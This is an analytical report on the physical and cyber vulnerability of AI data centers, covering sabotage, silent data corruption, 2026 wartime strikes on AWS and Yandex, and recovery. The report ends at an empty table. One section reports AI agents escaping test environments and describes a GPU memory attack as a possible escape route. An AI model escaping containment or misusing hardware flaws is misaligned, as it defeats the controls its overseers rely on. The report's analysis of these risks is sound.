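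In August 2023 the security company Trellix also reported nine flaws in CyberPower's data center management software and Dataprobe's power units. The flaws could have let an attacker cut off power to the connected servers. Trellix knew of no malicious use, and the two manufacturers released fixes. The Next Web refers to a July 2026 report that someone who only rents GPUs could disrupt the power grid, presumably by making a cluster's power demand rise and fall sharply.

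The most serious official warning concerns Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States says works for the Chinese government. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and allied agencies published an advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*. They confirmed that the group had broken into organizations in communications, energy, transportation and water, and kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. It mostly used stolen passwords and tools already on the computers, so there was little malware for defenders to find.

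The group's choice of targets and its behavior didn't fit ordinary espionage, so the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war. In one case the intruders had reached a control system and could have moved to a second. The agencies also warned that the group could interfere with heating, ventilation and air conditioning in server rooms. Their advisory did not name AI data centers as victims, but data centers depend on the same kinds of utilities that the group had entered. China denies involvement.

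The advisory reported access and preparation but no sabotage. Getting from an office network to a control system is hard, and causing a particular kind of damage there requires knowledge of the equipment. An intruder may also lose access when the victim changes passwords or replaces machines. But five years is long enough to study a site, and an attacker saving access for a war has good reason not to use it earlier.

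Other cases show that hackers can do physical harm once they control such equipment. In a US government test in 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a 27-ton diesel generator by sending commands to the equipment that connected it to the grid. Data centers use large diesel generators for backup power. The security company Dragos reported that in January 2024 attackers interfered with heating controllers in Lviv, Ukraine, and left more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for almost two days in freezing weather. That attack is not known to have destroyed any major equipment.

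### Silent data corruption

Sabotage could also leave a chip running but make it give wrong answers without any error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. It is usually caused by a manufacturing defect or wear, and the errors may appear only at certain temperatures or in certain calculations. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), a paper from Facebook (now Meta), describes a processor that gave the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. The processor got many similar calculations right, which made the defect difficult to find.

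Such chips are rare, but large operators have many of them. Google's *Cores that don't count* (2021) reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. Alibaba tested more than a million processors and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 caused silent errors. In 2025 Meta reported about one fault per thousand devices for newer AI hardware. If that is right, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 100 faulty ones.

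Published figures from training runs instead measure how often silent data corruption interrupts work. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It attributed six to silent data corruption, or one every nine days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every day and a half. Google expected such errors to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two. Both companies could count only the errors they noticed, so the true rates are probably higher.

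Engineers could mistake sabotage for one of these accidents. If a run fails because a few chips miscalculate, they will probably remove those chips, go back to a saved copy of the model and carry on. They may never ask whether someone caused the errors or properly examine the chips they removed.

An A6000 runs out of spare rows after nine uncorrectable errors in one memory bank, and then reports itself as eligible for replacement. In GPUThor, Lin and colleagues reached that point within 18 hours with ECC on. They worry that dishonest owners could use the attack to get free cards, but the victim of an attack might also return the sabotaged card to Nvidia as defective.

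Still, covert sabotage of this kind is hard to get right. Training often tolerates small errors, and large ones cause jumps in the model's results that engineers notice. A saboteur has to keep the errors between those extremes for weeks. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a study of real faulty machines by a team that included Amazon researchers, found that the errors were usually small at each step but could still push a model toward different final weights. Different weights don't necessarily make a model worse, so even weeks of undetected sabotage might do no damage.

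Engineers can sometimes tell whether a defect or an attack caused the errors. A defective chip tends to keep making the same mistakes when tested alone with clean software, while errors from malicious software should disappear. Errors in many unrelated chips at the same moment would also be suspicious. An attacker who corrupted only a few chips at the normal failure rate would be much harder to detect, but would also do less harm. Operators already repeat calculations and test chips regularly, and these precautions work whether the errors are accidental or deliberate.

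### What AI systems change

AI systems can do some of the work that these attacks require, such as searching unfamiliar firmware for flaws and trying stolen passwords across a network. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Some of the passwords in Claude's results didn't work, so the human operators had to check its output.

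Industrial control systems have so far been harder for AI systems to attack than office networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute and collaborators, reports tests on simulated networks of both kinds, using models released up to February 2026. The best run on the office network completed 22 of 32 steps. On the industrial network, the newest models completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of seven steps, and none completed more than three. Earlier models had seldom completed any. The simulated networks lacked the active defenders that a real attacker might face.

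Models have become much better at hacking since February, so those scores are already old, and the three steps are not good evidence of a limit. Better AI would probably help attackers most with management controllers and operational technology, because owners are slow to update them. A data center may have to interrupt customers' work to install new firmware, so a flaw that an AI system finds in an afternoon could remain unpatched for months. Defenders can use the same systems to find flaws first, but they still have to schedule the repairs.

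AI will probably help less with Rowhammer, since an attacker still needs a vulnerable card and days of trial and error. But AI agents often have permission to run programs on a company's machines, and most of these attacks start with that access. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking exercise in July 2026 and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the AI Security Institute in August. Neither used a hardware flaw. If an operator lets an agent run its own code on a vulnerable GPU, an attack like GPUThor could give the agent another way to escape.

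## What happened when data centers were attacked in war?

In 2026 Iran, Russia and Ukraine all attacked data centers. Customers who kept copies of their data far away mostly recovered it, while some others lost theirs permanently. The strikes disrupted ordinary cloud services much more than AI. Drones reached the sites of three supercomputers that the Russian company Yandex uses to train AI models, but Yandex says the machines survived.

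### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Iranian drones began attacking data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on March 1, 2026, in retaliation for an American and Israeli military campaign. Drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another struck close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size, according to *Cloud není připraven na válku* (2026), an article on the Czech news portal Centrum.cz.

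AWS divides each region into availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. A customer with copies in two zones can keep working if one zone fails. The attacks disabled two of the three zones in the UAE region. In Bahrain, a power failure disabled one zone in March. A second zone failed in April, and the whole region went offline.

Zones protect well against accidents because accidents in different places are mostly independent. If each zone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being down on a given day, two particular zones will both be down on about one day in a million. This calculation no longer applies when an enemy attacks several zones to disable a region. AWS acknowledged that the damage in Bahrain was more than its multi-zone design could withstand.

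AWS reported damage to the buildings, to their power supply and, in some cases, from the water used to put out the fires. A blast that breaks a roof may leave most of the servers intact, but engineers can't safely work among them until someone has inspected the structure, and dust and rain can get in meanwhile. Losing power stops the servers and their cooling. A server that stops suddenly loses whatever it held in memory and may leave files half-written, though it will usually restart when the power returns. Water can do more lasting harm because it carries dissolved salts that conduct electricity, so wet circuit boards can short out or corrode, even in rooms the fire never reached. AWS hasn't said how much of its loss came from each cause.

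Centrum.cz lists failures in AWS's rented virtual machines (EC2), file storage (S3), two database services (DynamoDB and RDS) and Lambda, which runs short programs on demand. As a result, online shops, delivery companies and payment services in the Gulf also went down. The outages affected some banking operations too, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. AWS stopped billing customers in the affected regions and had given them $150 million in credits by the end of April.

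On September 15, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS said it could not recover anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Most customers had already left, because AWS had advised them to move after the first Bahrain zone failed. AWS has not disclosed how much data it lost or how many customers that data belonged to. It plans to replace the damaged equipment in the UAE and to give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027.

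Some of the losses may have happened after the spring. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who claimed responsibility for the strikes, announced on July 21 that they had destroyed the Bahrain facility with missiles. Centrum.cz reported that European Space Agency satellite images confirmed the extent of the damage. If these reports are correct, the July attack may have destroyed drives that AWS could still have read in June.

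Iran has also threatened a site built specifically for AI. On March 31, it declared 18 American technology companies, including Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco, legitimate military targets. Those three are partners in Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt complex for OpenAI that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi. In April, an Iranian military spokesman threatened in a video to destroy the site if the United States attacked Iran's power plants.

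Reuters reported in September that the UAE was revising its plans for a major AI data center project after the Iranian attacks, and considering dispersed sites and underground or blast-resistant buildings. The Times of Israel's version of the report doesn't name the project, but Stargate UAE is the obvious candidate. The strikes on Amazon's general cloud data centers may make it more expensive to house AI hardware in the Gulf, although they are not known to have destroyed any AI hardware.

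### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers

On September 23, 2026, Russia began a campaign against data centers in Ukraine. By October 8, it had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, some more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026). The companies include Virtual Systems, MiroHost, CosmoNova, DataGroup and CityHost, which are mostly internet providers and web hosts rather than AI developers.

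The Russian Defense Ministry claimed that the data centers processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces. Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex* reports that the ministry also called the strikes a "forced digital detox", which suggests that the ministry wanted to cut off the public as well.

The known effects were fairly brief. The Free Press Journal's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days*, which relays Reuters, says that some data centers suspended operations and that one attack briefly left 100,000 households without internet. Two file-sharing sites also went offline because their servers were in the damaged buildings. Much less is public about data that Ukrainian companies lost permanently. They have good reason to keep quiet, because revealing what still works would help Russia choose its next target.

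Ukraine had moved some of its most important data abroad years earlier. In February 2022, just before the full-scale invasion, its parliament changed the law to let ministries store data outside the country, and AWS says it helped to move more than 10 petabytes that year. Russia can't destroy those copies by bombing Kyiv, but smaller companies that kept all their data in one Ukrainian building had no such protection.

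### Three Yandex sites in four days

Ukraine then struck Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs the country's main search engine, a taxi service, a payment system and a public cloud. Drones hit three of its five or six large data centers (sources differ on the total).

| Site | Night of the strike | What it housed | What Yandex confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sasovo, Ryazan region | October 7–8 | Tens of thousands of servers, including the supercomputers Chervonenkis and Lyapunov | A fire; all operations stopped |
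| Kaluga | October 8–9 | More than 3,800 racks, with 63 megawatts of power | Several modules completely disabled |
| Vladimir | October 10–11 | The supercomputer Galushkin | Damage to infrastructure; all operations stopped |

Sources disagree about which Yandex data center was hit first and which is the largest. UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers* puts the Kaluga strike before the Sasovo one, but Meduza reported the Sasovo fire on October 8, the day before Yandex announced the damage at Kaluga. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* calls Sasovo the company's largest site, while Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* names Kaluga. Kaluga is more likely, since it has about 50 percent more power than some of Yandex's other data centers.

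Yandex's taxi, food delivery, email and payment services all had problems. So did many organizations that rent its servers, including Russian Railways, T-Bank, several state news agencies and the Dodo pizza chain, which couldn't take orders. Users in Kazakhstan, Serbia, Belarus and Armenia reported outages too. After the third strike, Yandex warned cloud customers that its remaining equipment was unstable and advised them to use any other recovery plan they had, according to Cybernews' *Drone attack takes another Yandex data center offline* (2026).

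A person familiar with Yandex's systems had told The Bell, an independent Russian business outlet, that the company could lose one data center without critical consequences, but that losing two would cause serious problems and losing three could endanger its core services. As it turned out, Yandex restored some of them within days.

The cloud took longer to recover, with key services running again on October 23 and Yandex declaring the emergency over from November 19, according to Kommersant's *«Яндекс» заявил о возвращении к привычному режиму работы облаков* (2026). Part of the added capacity came from new zones opened in October and November. Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026) reports that Yandex set up one new zone in 13 days. It also mentions later strikes on sites belonging to Sber and VK, two other large Russian technology groups.

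Yandex recovered 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and said the other 2.84 percent could not be recovered. It blamed critical damage to equipment and the customers' own lack of backups. It restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Disk, its consumer storage service. The two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. A good explanation for the gap is that Yandex automatically copies files in its cloud storage to several data centers, whereas businesses that rented virtual machines had to arrange and pay for their own backups. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that new virtual machines have had backups turned on by default since the strikes.

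The figure of 2.84 percent also doesn't show whether many customers lost a few files each or a few businesses lost everything.

Yandex did not charge for its cloud in October, but it rewrote its user agreements to exclude liability for drone attacks. It later withdrew its financial forecast for 2026. Its third-quarter accounts did not include the cost of the strikes, so there is still no public figure for the total cost.

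### What was Ukraine aiming at?

The Sasovo data center occupies former premises of Sasta, a machine-tool factory that supplies Russia's defense industry and is under Western sanctions. The drones hit the factory grounds, and Ukraine did not at first say what the target was. If the strike on Sasovo had been the only one, it would be quite plausible that Ukraine was aiming at the factory and set fire to the data center by accident.

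The next two strikes make this less likely, because Sasta's location beside the Sasovo data center doesn't explain why drones hit Yandex at Kaluga and Vladimir within three days. Firepoint, a Ukrainian arms manufacturer, said Ukraine had used Firepoint drones against the Kaluga data center, according to IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia*. After the Sasovo strike, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine responds "in mirror-like fashion" to attacks on its own data centers, though he gave no details. Ukraine probably meant to hit Yandex at all three sites, and it may have been glad to damage Sasta too.

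It is much less clear that Ukraine was trying to slow down Russian AI. The Kaluga site mainly runs Yandex's internal services and cloud, and Ukraine said it was responding to Russian strikes, which had disrupted ordinary internet services. The supercomputers may have been in danger only because Yandex kept them in the same buildings as everything else.

### Did the supercomputers survive?

The three machines are old and small by current standards. Chervonenkis has 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips, according to Yandex's *Supercomputers*. Galushkin has 1,088, and Lyapunov, the slowest of the three, probably has about 1,000. An A100 does roughly a third as many AI calculations per second as an H100, so the three together equal about 1,200 H100s, or around a thousandth of the Stargate site in Abilene. They still matter to Russia because Yandex has used them to train YandexGPT, one of the country's leading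 language models, and sanctions make them hard to replace.

T-invariant, an independent Russian science outlet, interviewed four specialists after the strikes, in an article that Meduza (2026) republished on October 15. They were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had suffered serious damage, mainly because of the way the company cools its servers. Fans draw in outside air, push it through filters and blow it past the racks. During a fire that air is full of soot, which is largely carbon and conducts electricity. Particles that settle between the closely spaced contacts on a circuit board can cause short circuits, and other products of combustion corrode the metal, so a server can fail even if the fire never reaches it.

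The article estimated that cleaning the machines could take months and replacing damaged chips could take years. Jauns.lv's *Ukrainas dronu triecienos cietušo "Yandex" superdatoru atjaunošana varētu prasīt vairākus gadus* reported that specialists who spoke to the Russian channel TV Rain expected at least half a year of cleaning if the machines had only drawn in soot, and one to three years of restoration if they had burned.

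Yandex contradicted these estimates on October 26. Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) quotes the company saying that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it was setting them up at new locations. A source close to Yandex told Forbes Russia that they are independent machines, so the company doesn't have to house them together. Yandex gave no date for switching them back on, and no outsider has publicly confirmed their condition.

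The specialists described a real danger, but they had not examined the machines. Yandex had examined them, but it also had an incentive to reassure investors. Its account is plausible, because a fire can stop a whole site without filling every hall with smoke, and fans that lose power early stop drawing in soot. Satellite pictures from Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty show damage to five of the nine buildings at Vladimir, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony smetly superpočítač Galuškin*, but the pictures can't show the condition of the racks inside. The machines probably survived in some form. Yandex could support its stronger claim that they were undamaged by publishing a new speed test of all three.

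Yandex's AI work may have suffered even though its supercomputers survived the drone attacks. According to CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026), an executive in charge of Yandex's voice assistant told Forbes in September that the company uses some servers to answer users' requests by day and to train models at night. If Yandex lost such servers, or needed them around the clock for its customers, it had less capacity for training.

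### Why some customers lost more than others

Amazon and Yandex had each spread their data over several zones, but the attacks reached more than one zone at both companies. AWS generally keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometers of each other. Yandex's three damaged sites are between about 200 and 370 kilometers apart, which would be ample against a flood or a power cut, but all three were within range of Ukrainian drones. Having copies in another country helped Amazon's customers, though some may not have had that option, because governments often require banks and public bodies to keep data within the country.

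Operators have good reason to build data centers close together, because signals take time to travel and a bank that updates two copies of an account at once wants them to match almost immediately. Yandex Cloud's *Infrastructure updates* announced a new zone for 2026 near the existing Vladimir site, with a delay of less than a millisecond between the two. Such a pair works very well when one building has a fault, but in a war, one night's attack could reach both.

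Amazon's customers in Bahrain had weeks between the failure of the first zone and that of the second, while Yandex's customers had one night between Sasovo and Kaluga and two more before Vladimir. This difference matters because a company with one petabyte of data and a 10-gigabit connection needs more than nine days to copy it, even at full speed. Many Gulf customers could do this after the first strike, but a Yandex customer of the same size needed to have copied its data before the attacks began.

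Yandex had more warning than its customers. Russia had been striking Ukrainian data centers for two weeks, and the Kremlin had already ordered operators to prepare for drone attacks. An operator can copy important data in two weeks, but it can't build another data center in that time.

Both companies restored service without waiting for repairs. Amazon moved customers to data centers in other countries, while Yandex opened new zones and arranged for competing cloud companies to take some of its customers. They could do this because they or their competitors had spare machines, which would be harder to find for AI work while accelerators are scarce.

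Russian forces attacked some Ukrainian sites again after damaging them, so an owner who repairs a building during a war and reinstalls expensive servers may lose those too. Meduza suggests that Yandex could move to smaller sites, as the Russian online retailer Wildberries did with its stock after Ukrainian strikes on its large warehouses.

The cases differ most in access to replacement chips. Amazon can buy from Nvidia and also designs its own accelerators, so it is limited mainly by money and waiting times. American export rules forbid the sale of A100s and newer Nvidia chips to Russia, so Yandex has to rely on smuggled chips, Chinese chips or machines it already owns. Ukrainian companies can import servers legally, but a small web host has to compete with the world's largest companies for scarce memory.

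### How long does rebuilding take?

To reopen a damaged data center, the owner has to make the building safe, restore the power, restore the cooling and test the servers, roughly in that sequence. The owner can order all the parts on the first day, so the total time is roughly the longest delivery time for an essential part plus the weeks needed for installation and testing.

Large transformers are often the slowest item to obtain. They reduce the voltage from the transmission grid to a level that a site can use, and some weigh hundreds of tons. Manufacturers build them to order in a few factories. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait in the United States at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. A year earlier, a US government advisory council had given a range of 80 to 210 weeks for the largest units.

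Cooling equipment usually arrives sooner. In 2025 a large chiller typically took six months to a year to arrive, though this varied widely with size and supplier. Liquid-cooled racks also need pumps, pipes and heat exchangers that match the servers, so an operator can't always substitute whatever is in stock.

The wait for accelerators changes quickly. UBS analysts reported that it fell from 8–11 months in late 2023 to 3–4 months in early 2024, as production caught up with demand. In 2026 memory is scarce again and Nvidia's largest customers reserve supplies far in advance, so a buyer who suddenly needs 100,000 chips might wait much longer than that. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant that Yandex could wait up to six months for replacement equipment, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). That estimate is not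 specific to accelerators, and advanced Nvidia chips would probably take longer.

Judging by these figures, less expensive equipment may be what delays reopening. Suppose a strike destroys a site's main transformers, its chillers and a tenth of its accelerators. The new accelerators might arrive in six months and the chillers in nine, but the site would still lack grid power for more than a year and a half after that. The owner could shorten the wait by finding a used transformer, taking one from another project or running on gas turbines, if it could get them.

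It could also move the surviving accelerators elsewhere, as Yandex says it did. That was relatively easy for air-cooled servers from 2021, which fit in many data centers. Newer liquid-cooled racks can go only in buildings designed for them, which are usually full.

### What idle hardware costs

Accelerators lose value while they sit idle, even if an attack leaves them undamaged. For example, if $10 billion worth of chips lost value evenly over a useful life of five years, each idle month would cost the owner about $167 million. Six idle months would cost $1 billion, and a 128-week wait for a transformer would cost about $4.9 billion.

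The chips don't wear out while switched off, but they lose value as newer ones appear that do the same work more cheaply. The even rate is a simplification, because chips may lose more of their value in the first years or hold it longer when supplies are short. The sum also leaves out the owner's lost income, which could well be larger than the fall in value.

An idle data center saves electricity, but the savings are much smaller than the cost of leaving the site unused. The server maker Foxconn estimates a one-gigawatt data center with the next generation of chips will cost up to $47 billion, according to razomua.media's *Why Nvidia Data Centers Cool with Liquid Hotter Than a Hot Tub*. Spread over six years, that is almost $8 billion a year, compared with about $1.3 billion a year for electricity. Spare parts are cheap compared with such losses. If a spare transformer cost $10 million,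 it would pay for itself in the $10 billion example by preventing two days of idle time.

The same accounting understates the value of Yandex's hardware. On a five-year schedule, its A100s from 2021 would be worth almost nothing by now. But Yandex can't legally buy replacements, so they are worth far more to it than to a company that can order new ones. This is presumably why it moved all three supercomputers within 18 days of the first strike.

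## How does AI hardware compare with the power grid, water and other critical infrastructure?

Losing the power grid or the water supply would begin to kill people within days, whereas losing AI hardware would mostly cause financial losses and delays. However, banks, courts and hospitals notice within minutes when the cloud sites they use go down. Large training clusters are more like chip factories than waterworks, because a country could lose one and notice little effect until the next generation of products failed to arrive.

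### Operational, economic and strategic importance

Infrastructure has operational importance if services stop when it fails, economic importance if its loss wipes out investment or output, and strategic importance if its loss lets a country's rivals pull ahead. People who disagree about whether AI hardware is critical often have different kinds of importance in mind. For example, a bank may be most concerned about failures that stop it from processing payments, while a defense planner may be most concerned about China's progress in AI.

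Operational harm starts at once and usually ends when service comes back. Economic harm grows with every idle week. Strategic harm may take years to appear, or never appear if the rival wastes the time it has gained.

Cloud and inference sites matter mostly for operations, because their users are waiting for an answer. Training clusters matter mostly for strategy, if more compute produces decisively better AI. The distinction is rough, and any site that cost billions of dollars also matters economically.

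*Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projects that the United States will have 14.3 million AI accelerators and China 4.6 million. It argues that these totals matter less than how much compute a country can concentrate in a single AI lab. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would be only 0.7 percent of the American total, so losing it would barely affect cloud customers. But if a developer had no other cluster of that size, the loss could delay a leading model by months.

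### The London outage of October 2026

Accidents are the best evidence of how important a data center is to operations, because they stop services without a war happening at the same time. At 6:53 a.m. on October 20, 2026, a data center serving one of the three availability zones in Google's London cloud region lost its outside power. According to Google Cloud (2026), work then moved from the failed zone to other zones and regions, which caused delays and errors across the region, even in zones that still had power.

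Google says it resolved the main problem in 6 hours and 8 minutes. ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained* puts the outage at roughly eight hours, perhaps because it includes the time until a later notice that very few customers still had trouble.

CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the failure affected 38 services. Customers of the digital bank Revolut couldn't pay by card, withdraw cash or transfer money for several hours, and the problems spread across Europe. Customers of Lloyds, Halifax, Bank of Scotland and HSBC also had problems with their accounts. IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) adds that the video system for remote court appearances in England and Wales was down all morning, apparently delaying several hearings. A family firm in Preston that delivers vegetables couldn't download its orders.

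The effects are hard to measure. An outage-monitoring site had more than 1,500 reports about Revolut shortly after 8 a.m., but these complaints don't show how many customers were affected. Nobody seems to have published a total for the financial loss.

A larger outage came the next month, when Microsoft 365, which many organizations use for email and meetings, failed worldwide for most of a day on November 12 and 13. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites an estimate by the rating agency Morningstar DBRS of $300 million to $500 million in insured losses. The total cost must have been higher, because many victims will have had no insurance for it. A software defect caused the outage, so the estimate reflects a day without a widely used service and doesn't include the cost of losing a building.

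Financial Express also cites a tracker that counted 62 major outages at four large cloud companies between January 2020 and November 10, 2026. Eighteen of them were in 2026, compared with an average of about seven a year before that, though the tracker may just have become better at spotting them. Either way, companies have had plenty of practice at recovering from outages of a few hours, but much less with outages that last for months, like those that followed the strikes in the Gulf.

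### How much do hospitals, utilities and armies depend on AI?

The London outage shows how much people depend on cloud computing, most of which isn't AI. The Microsoft outage is a slightly better test of dependence on AI, because it also disabled its AI assistant, Copilot. But the harms that Financial Express and CityNews list for police, pharmacists and hospitals came mainly from losing email and messaging. British police forces couldn't receive online crime reports, and pharmacists warned of late prescriptions because the health service's email was affected. Canadian hospitals lost email and in some cases Teams, Microsoft's program for meetings and chat.

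Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* argues that AI is already essential. The group wants the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, so it has reason to stress how widely people use it. It cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees and 51 percent of state and local employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. Like the American Security Project's figure for infrastructure operators, these percentages measure use. People can use a tool every day without depending on it, so a better measure of dependence is what staff would do if the AI stopped working.

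Hospitals would probably manage without AI. The usual examples of medical AI are programs that flag suspicious scans or draft notes, which doctors did themselves until recently. Patients would wait longer, and doctors might miss a few tumors that the software would have caught. An operating theater doesn't need a language model, but it does need electricity, clean water and patient records, which may well be stored in a cloud data center.

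Utilities use AI to predict which equipment will fail, spot anomalies in the grid and manage demand. According to a 2024 US Department of Energy report cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, researchers and industry have long used machine learning on data from sensors, meters and power plants. Losing these tools would make forecasts worse, and operators would have to keep more power plants in reserve, which is expensive but less serious than a blackout. Much of this software probably runs on ordinary computers owned by the utility, in which case the loss of a large AI site wouldn't affect it. The Energy Department also warned that generative AI can give inconsistent answers, which is a good reason not to let it control a grid without supervision.

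Banks may depend on AI more than utilities do. They have used it to detect fraud for more than a decade, and payments arrive too quickly for people to check. A bank whose fraud detection failed would have to block honest customers, accept more fraud or fall back on simple rules. These fraud models, too, are often small enough to run without a large cluster.

Armed forces are the hardest to judge, because much of the evidence is secret. The US military uses AI to schedule maintenance and plan logistics. In 2026 it made Palantir's Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help commanders make decisions, a permanent program, and it intends to adopt it throughout its command systems. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that AI tools helped with real-time targeting in the war with Iran. A commander who lost these tools could still fight but would choose targets more slowly, which might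 matter a great deal against an enemy with working AI. Classified systems may run at separate sites, so destroying a commercial data center wouldn't necessarily disable them.

Dependence on AI will increase when organizations get rid of the people and procedures that could take over from it. An insurer that has dismissed its claims staff, for example, can't quickly rehire them. Software development may also be growing dependent on AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2025 survey in which 51 percent of professional developers used AI tools every day. If those tools disappeared, finished programs would keep running, but developers might take longer to repair security flaws, including flaws that attackers had found with their own AI.

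### AI sites and the grid

AI sites depend on the power grid far more than the grid depends on them. The London outage was one of several in 2026 that began with a power supply problem. In the Netherlands in July, the voltage on a utility's line dropped for three milliseconds, a protective breaker tripped, and the cooling then failed. Google Cloud (2026) reports a total interruption of 14 hours and 55 minutes to three of its services. In May, lightning disturbed the voltage at a Microsoft site in the western United States and similarly affected its cooling. Rising temperatures forced shutdowns in two availability zones, and the outage lasted 22 hours.

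These failures lasted far longer than the disturbances that caused them because a data center has many parts that must all keep working. Batteries can take over from the grid within milliseconds, but they often supply only the servers, so chillers and pumps may stop, and the servers heat up until cooling restarts. Ordinary maintenance can also cause outages. In March 2026, planned work by a power supplier cut off several racks at Nebius, a company that rents out AI accelerators. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) reports several more unannounced interruptions over the next few hours.

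Simonovich and Beato say in *Why data centres are reshaping resilience and cybersecurity for critical infrastructure* that most data centers aim for at least 12 hours of backup power and water. That is enough for most power cuts but not for the loss of a large transformer. They also say that data centers typically have on-site generation that could run the whole facility indefinitely. It is hard to see how both statements can be true of most sites, since a site that could run indefinitely would have little reason to aim for 12 hours of backup. Simonovich works for Siemens Energy, which sells such generating equipment. Gas turbines also need a steady supply of gas, so a site that relies on them may depend on a pipeline instead of the grid.

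If every AI data center shut down gradually, the power grid would keep working and have electricity to spare. All the world's data centers used 1.5 percent of global electricity in 2024.

A sudden shutdown is more dangerous. Supply must constantly match demand, so when a large consumer disconnects, frequency and voltage rise until operators reduce supply. In July 2024, after a fault on a transmission line, data centers in northern Virginia switched to backup power and the grid suddenly lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid. Operators kept the system stable. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, Colossus 2 in Memphis alone could draw about that much at full load, including cooling. Moving its work elsewhere could also cause a sudden jump in demand at the new location.

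The grid might come to depend on AI sites in two ways. First, utilities might let AI in distant data centers decide which power plants run, and then lose the ability to do it themselves. A power cut could then stop the AI that operators needed to restore power. Utilities can avoid this fairly cheaply by running the software in their own control rooms and practicing without it.

A data center with its own gas turbines or reactor might also sell electricity to its neighbors, who would lose that supply if someone attacked the site. If the site normally used all the power it generated, supply and demand would fall by about the same amount. A region that relied on the site's spare power during heat waves would be worse off. The site could also make the region safer if its owner agreed to stop computing in an emergency and send the power to homes.

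### The same tests for each system

The power grid and the water supply are the clearest examples of infrastructure that keeps people alive. Texas health officials counted 246 deaths from the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power, and attributed most of them to the cold. Water is at least as urgent, because people survive only about three days without it. Tankers and bottled water can supply a town for a while but can hardly supply a large city. Water systems also need electricity for their pumps, which is one reason the grid comes first on most lists of critical infrastructure.

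A telecommunications failure can halt other systems within minutes. On November 13, 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration replaced some routers. IBTimes UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* reports that excessive data traffic then destabilized the agency's old telecommunications equipment. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports that the agency stopped departures nationwide from about 3:30 to 8:15 p.m. Airlines canceled about 12,500 flights that day, though not all because of the stop. The roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely.

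Losing one subsea cable would barely affect a country that has many, such as Britain or Japan. Tonga had only one international cable when a volcanic eruption cut it in January 2022, and the repair took about five weeks.

Oil differs from the others because countries can store it in large quantities. International Energy Agency members must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. No comparable reserve exists for compute. A company could store spare accelerators, but they would lose value every month, whereas stored oil remains useful for years.

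Chip factories are the closest comparison for training clusters. If every advanced factory stopped tomorrow, existing chips would keep working and there would be no immediate deaths, but the supply of new advanced chips would stop. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points to the dominance of TSMC and ASML, which would leave few alternative suppliers. Losing a cluster would remove only some of the existing chips. The five large sites compared earlier grew so quickly in 2026 that the industry could probably replace even a very large one, at a price, as long as the factories survived.

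In the table, (J) marks a judgment. The other cells name their source.

| System | Harm to life within days | Economic loss | Substitutes | Concentration | Time to restore | Effect on other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
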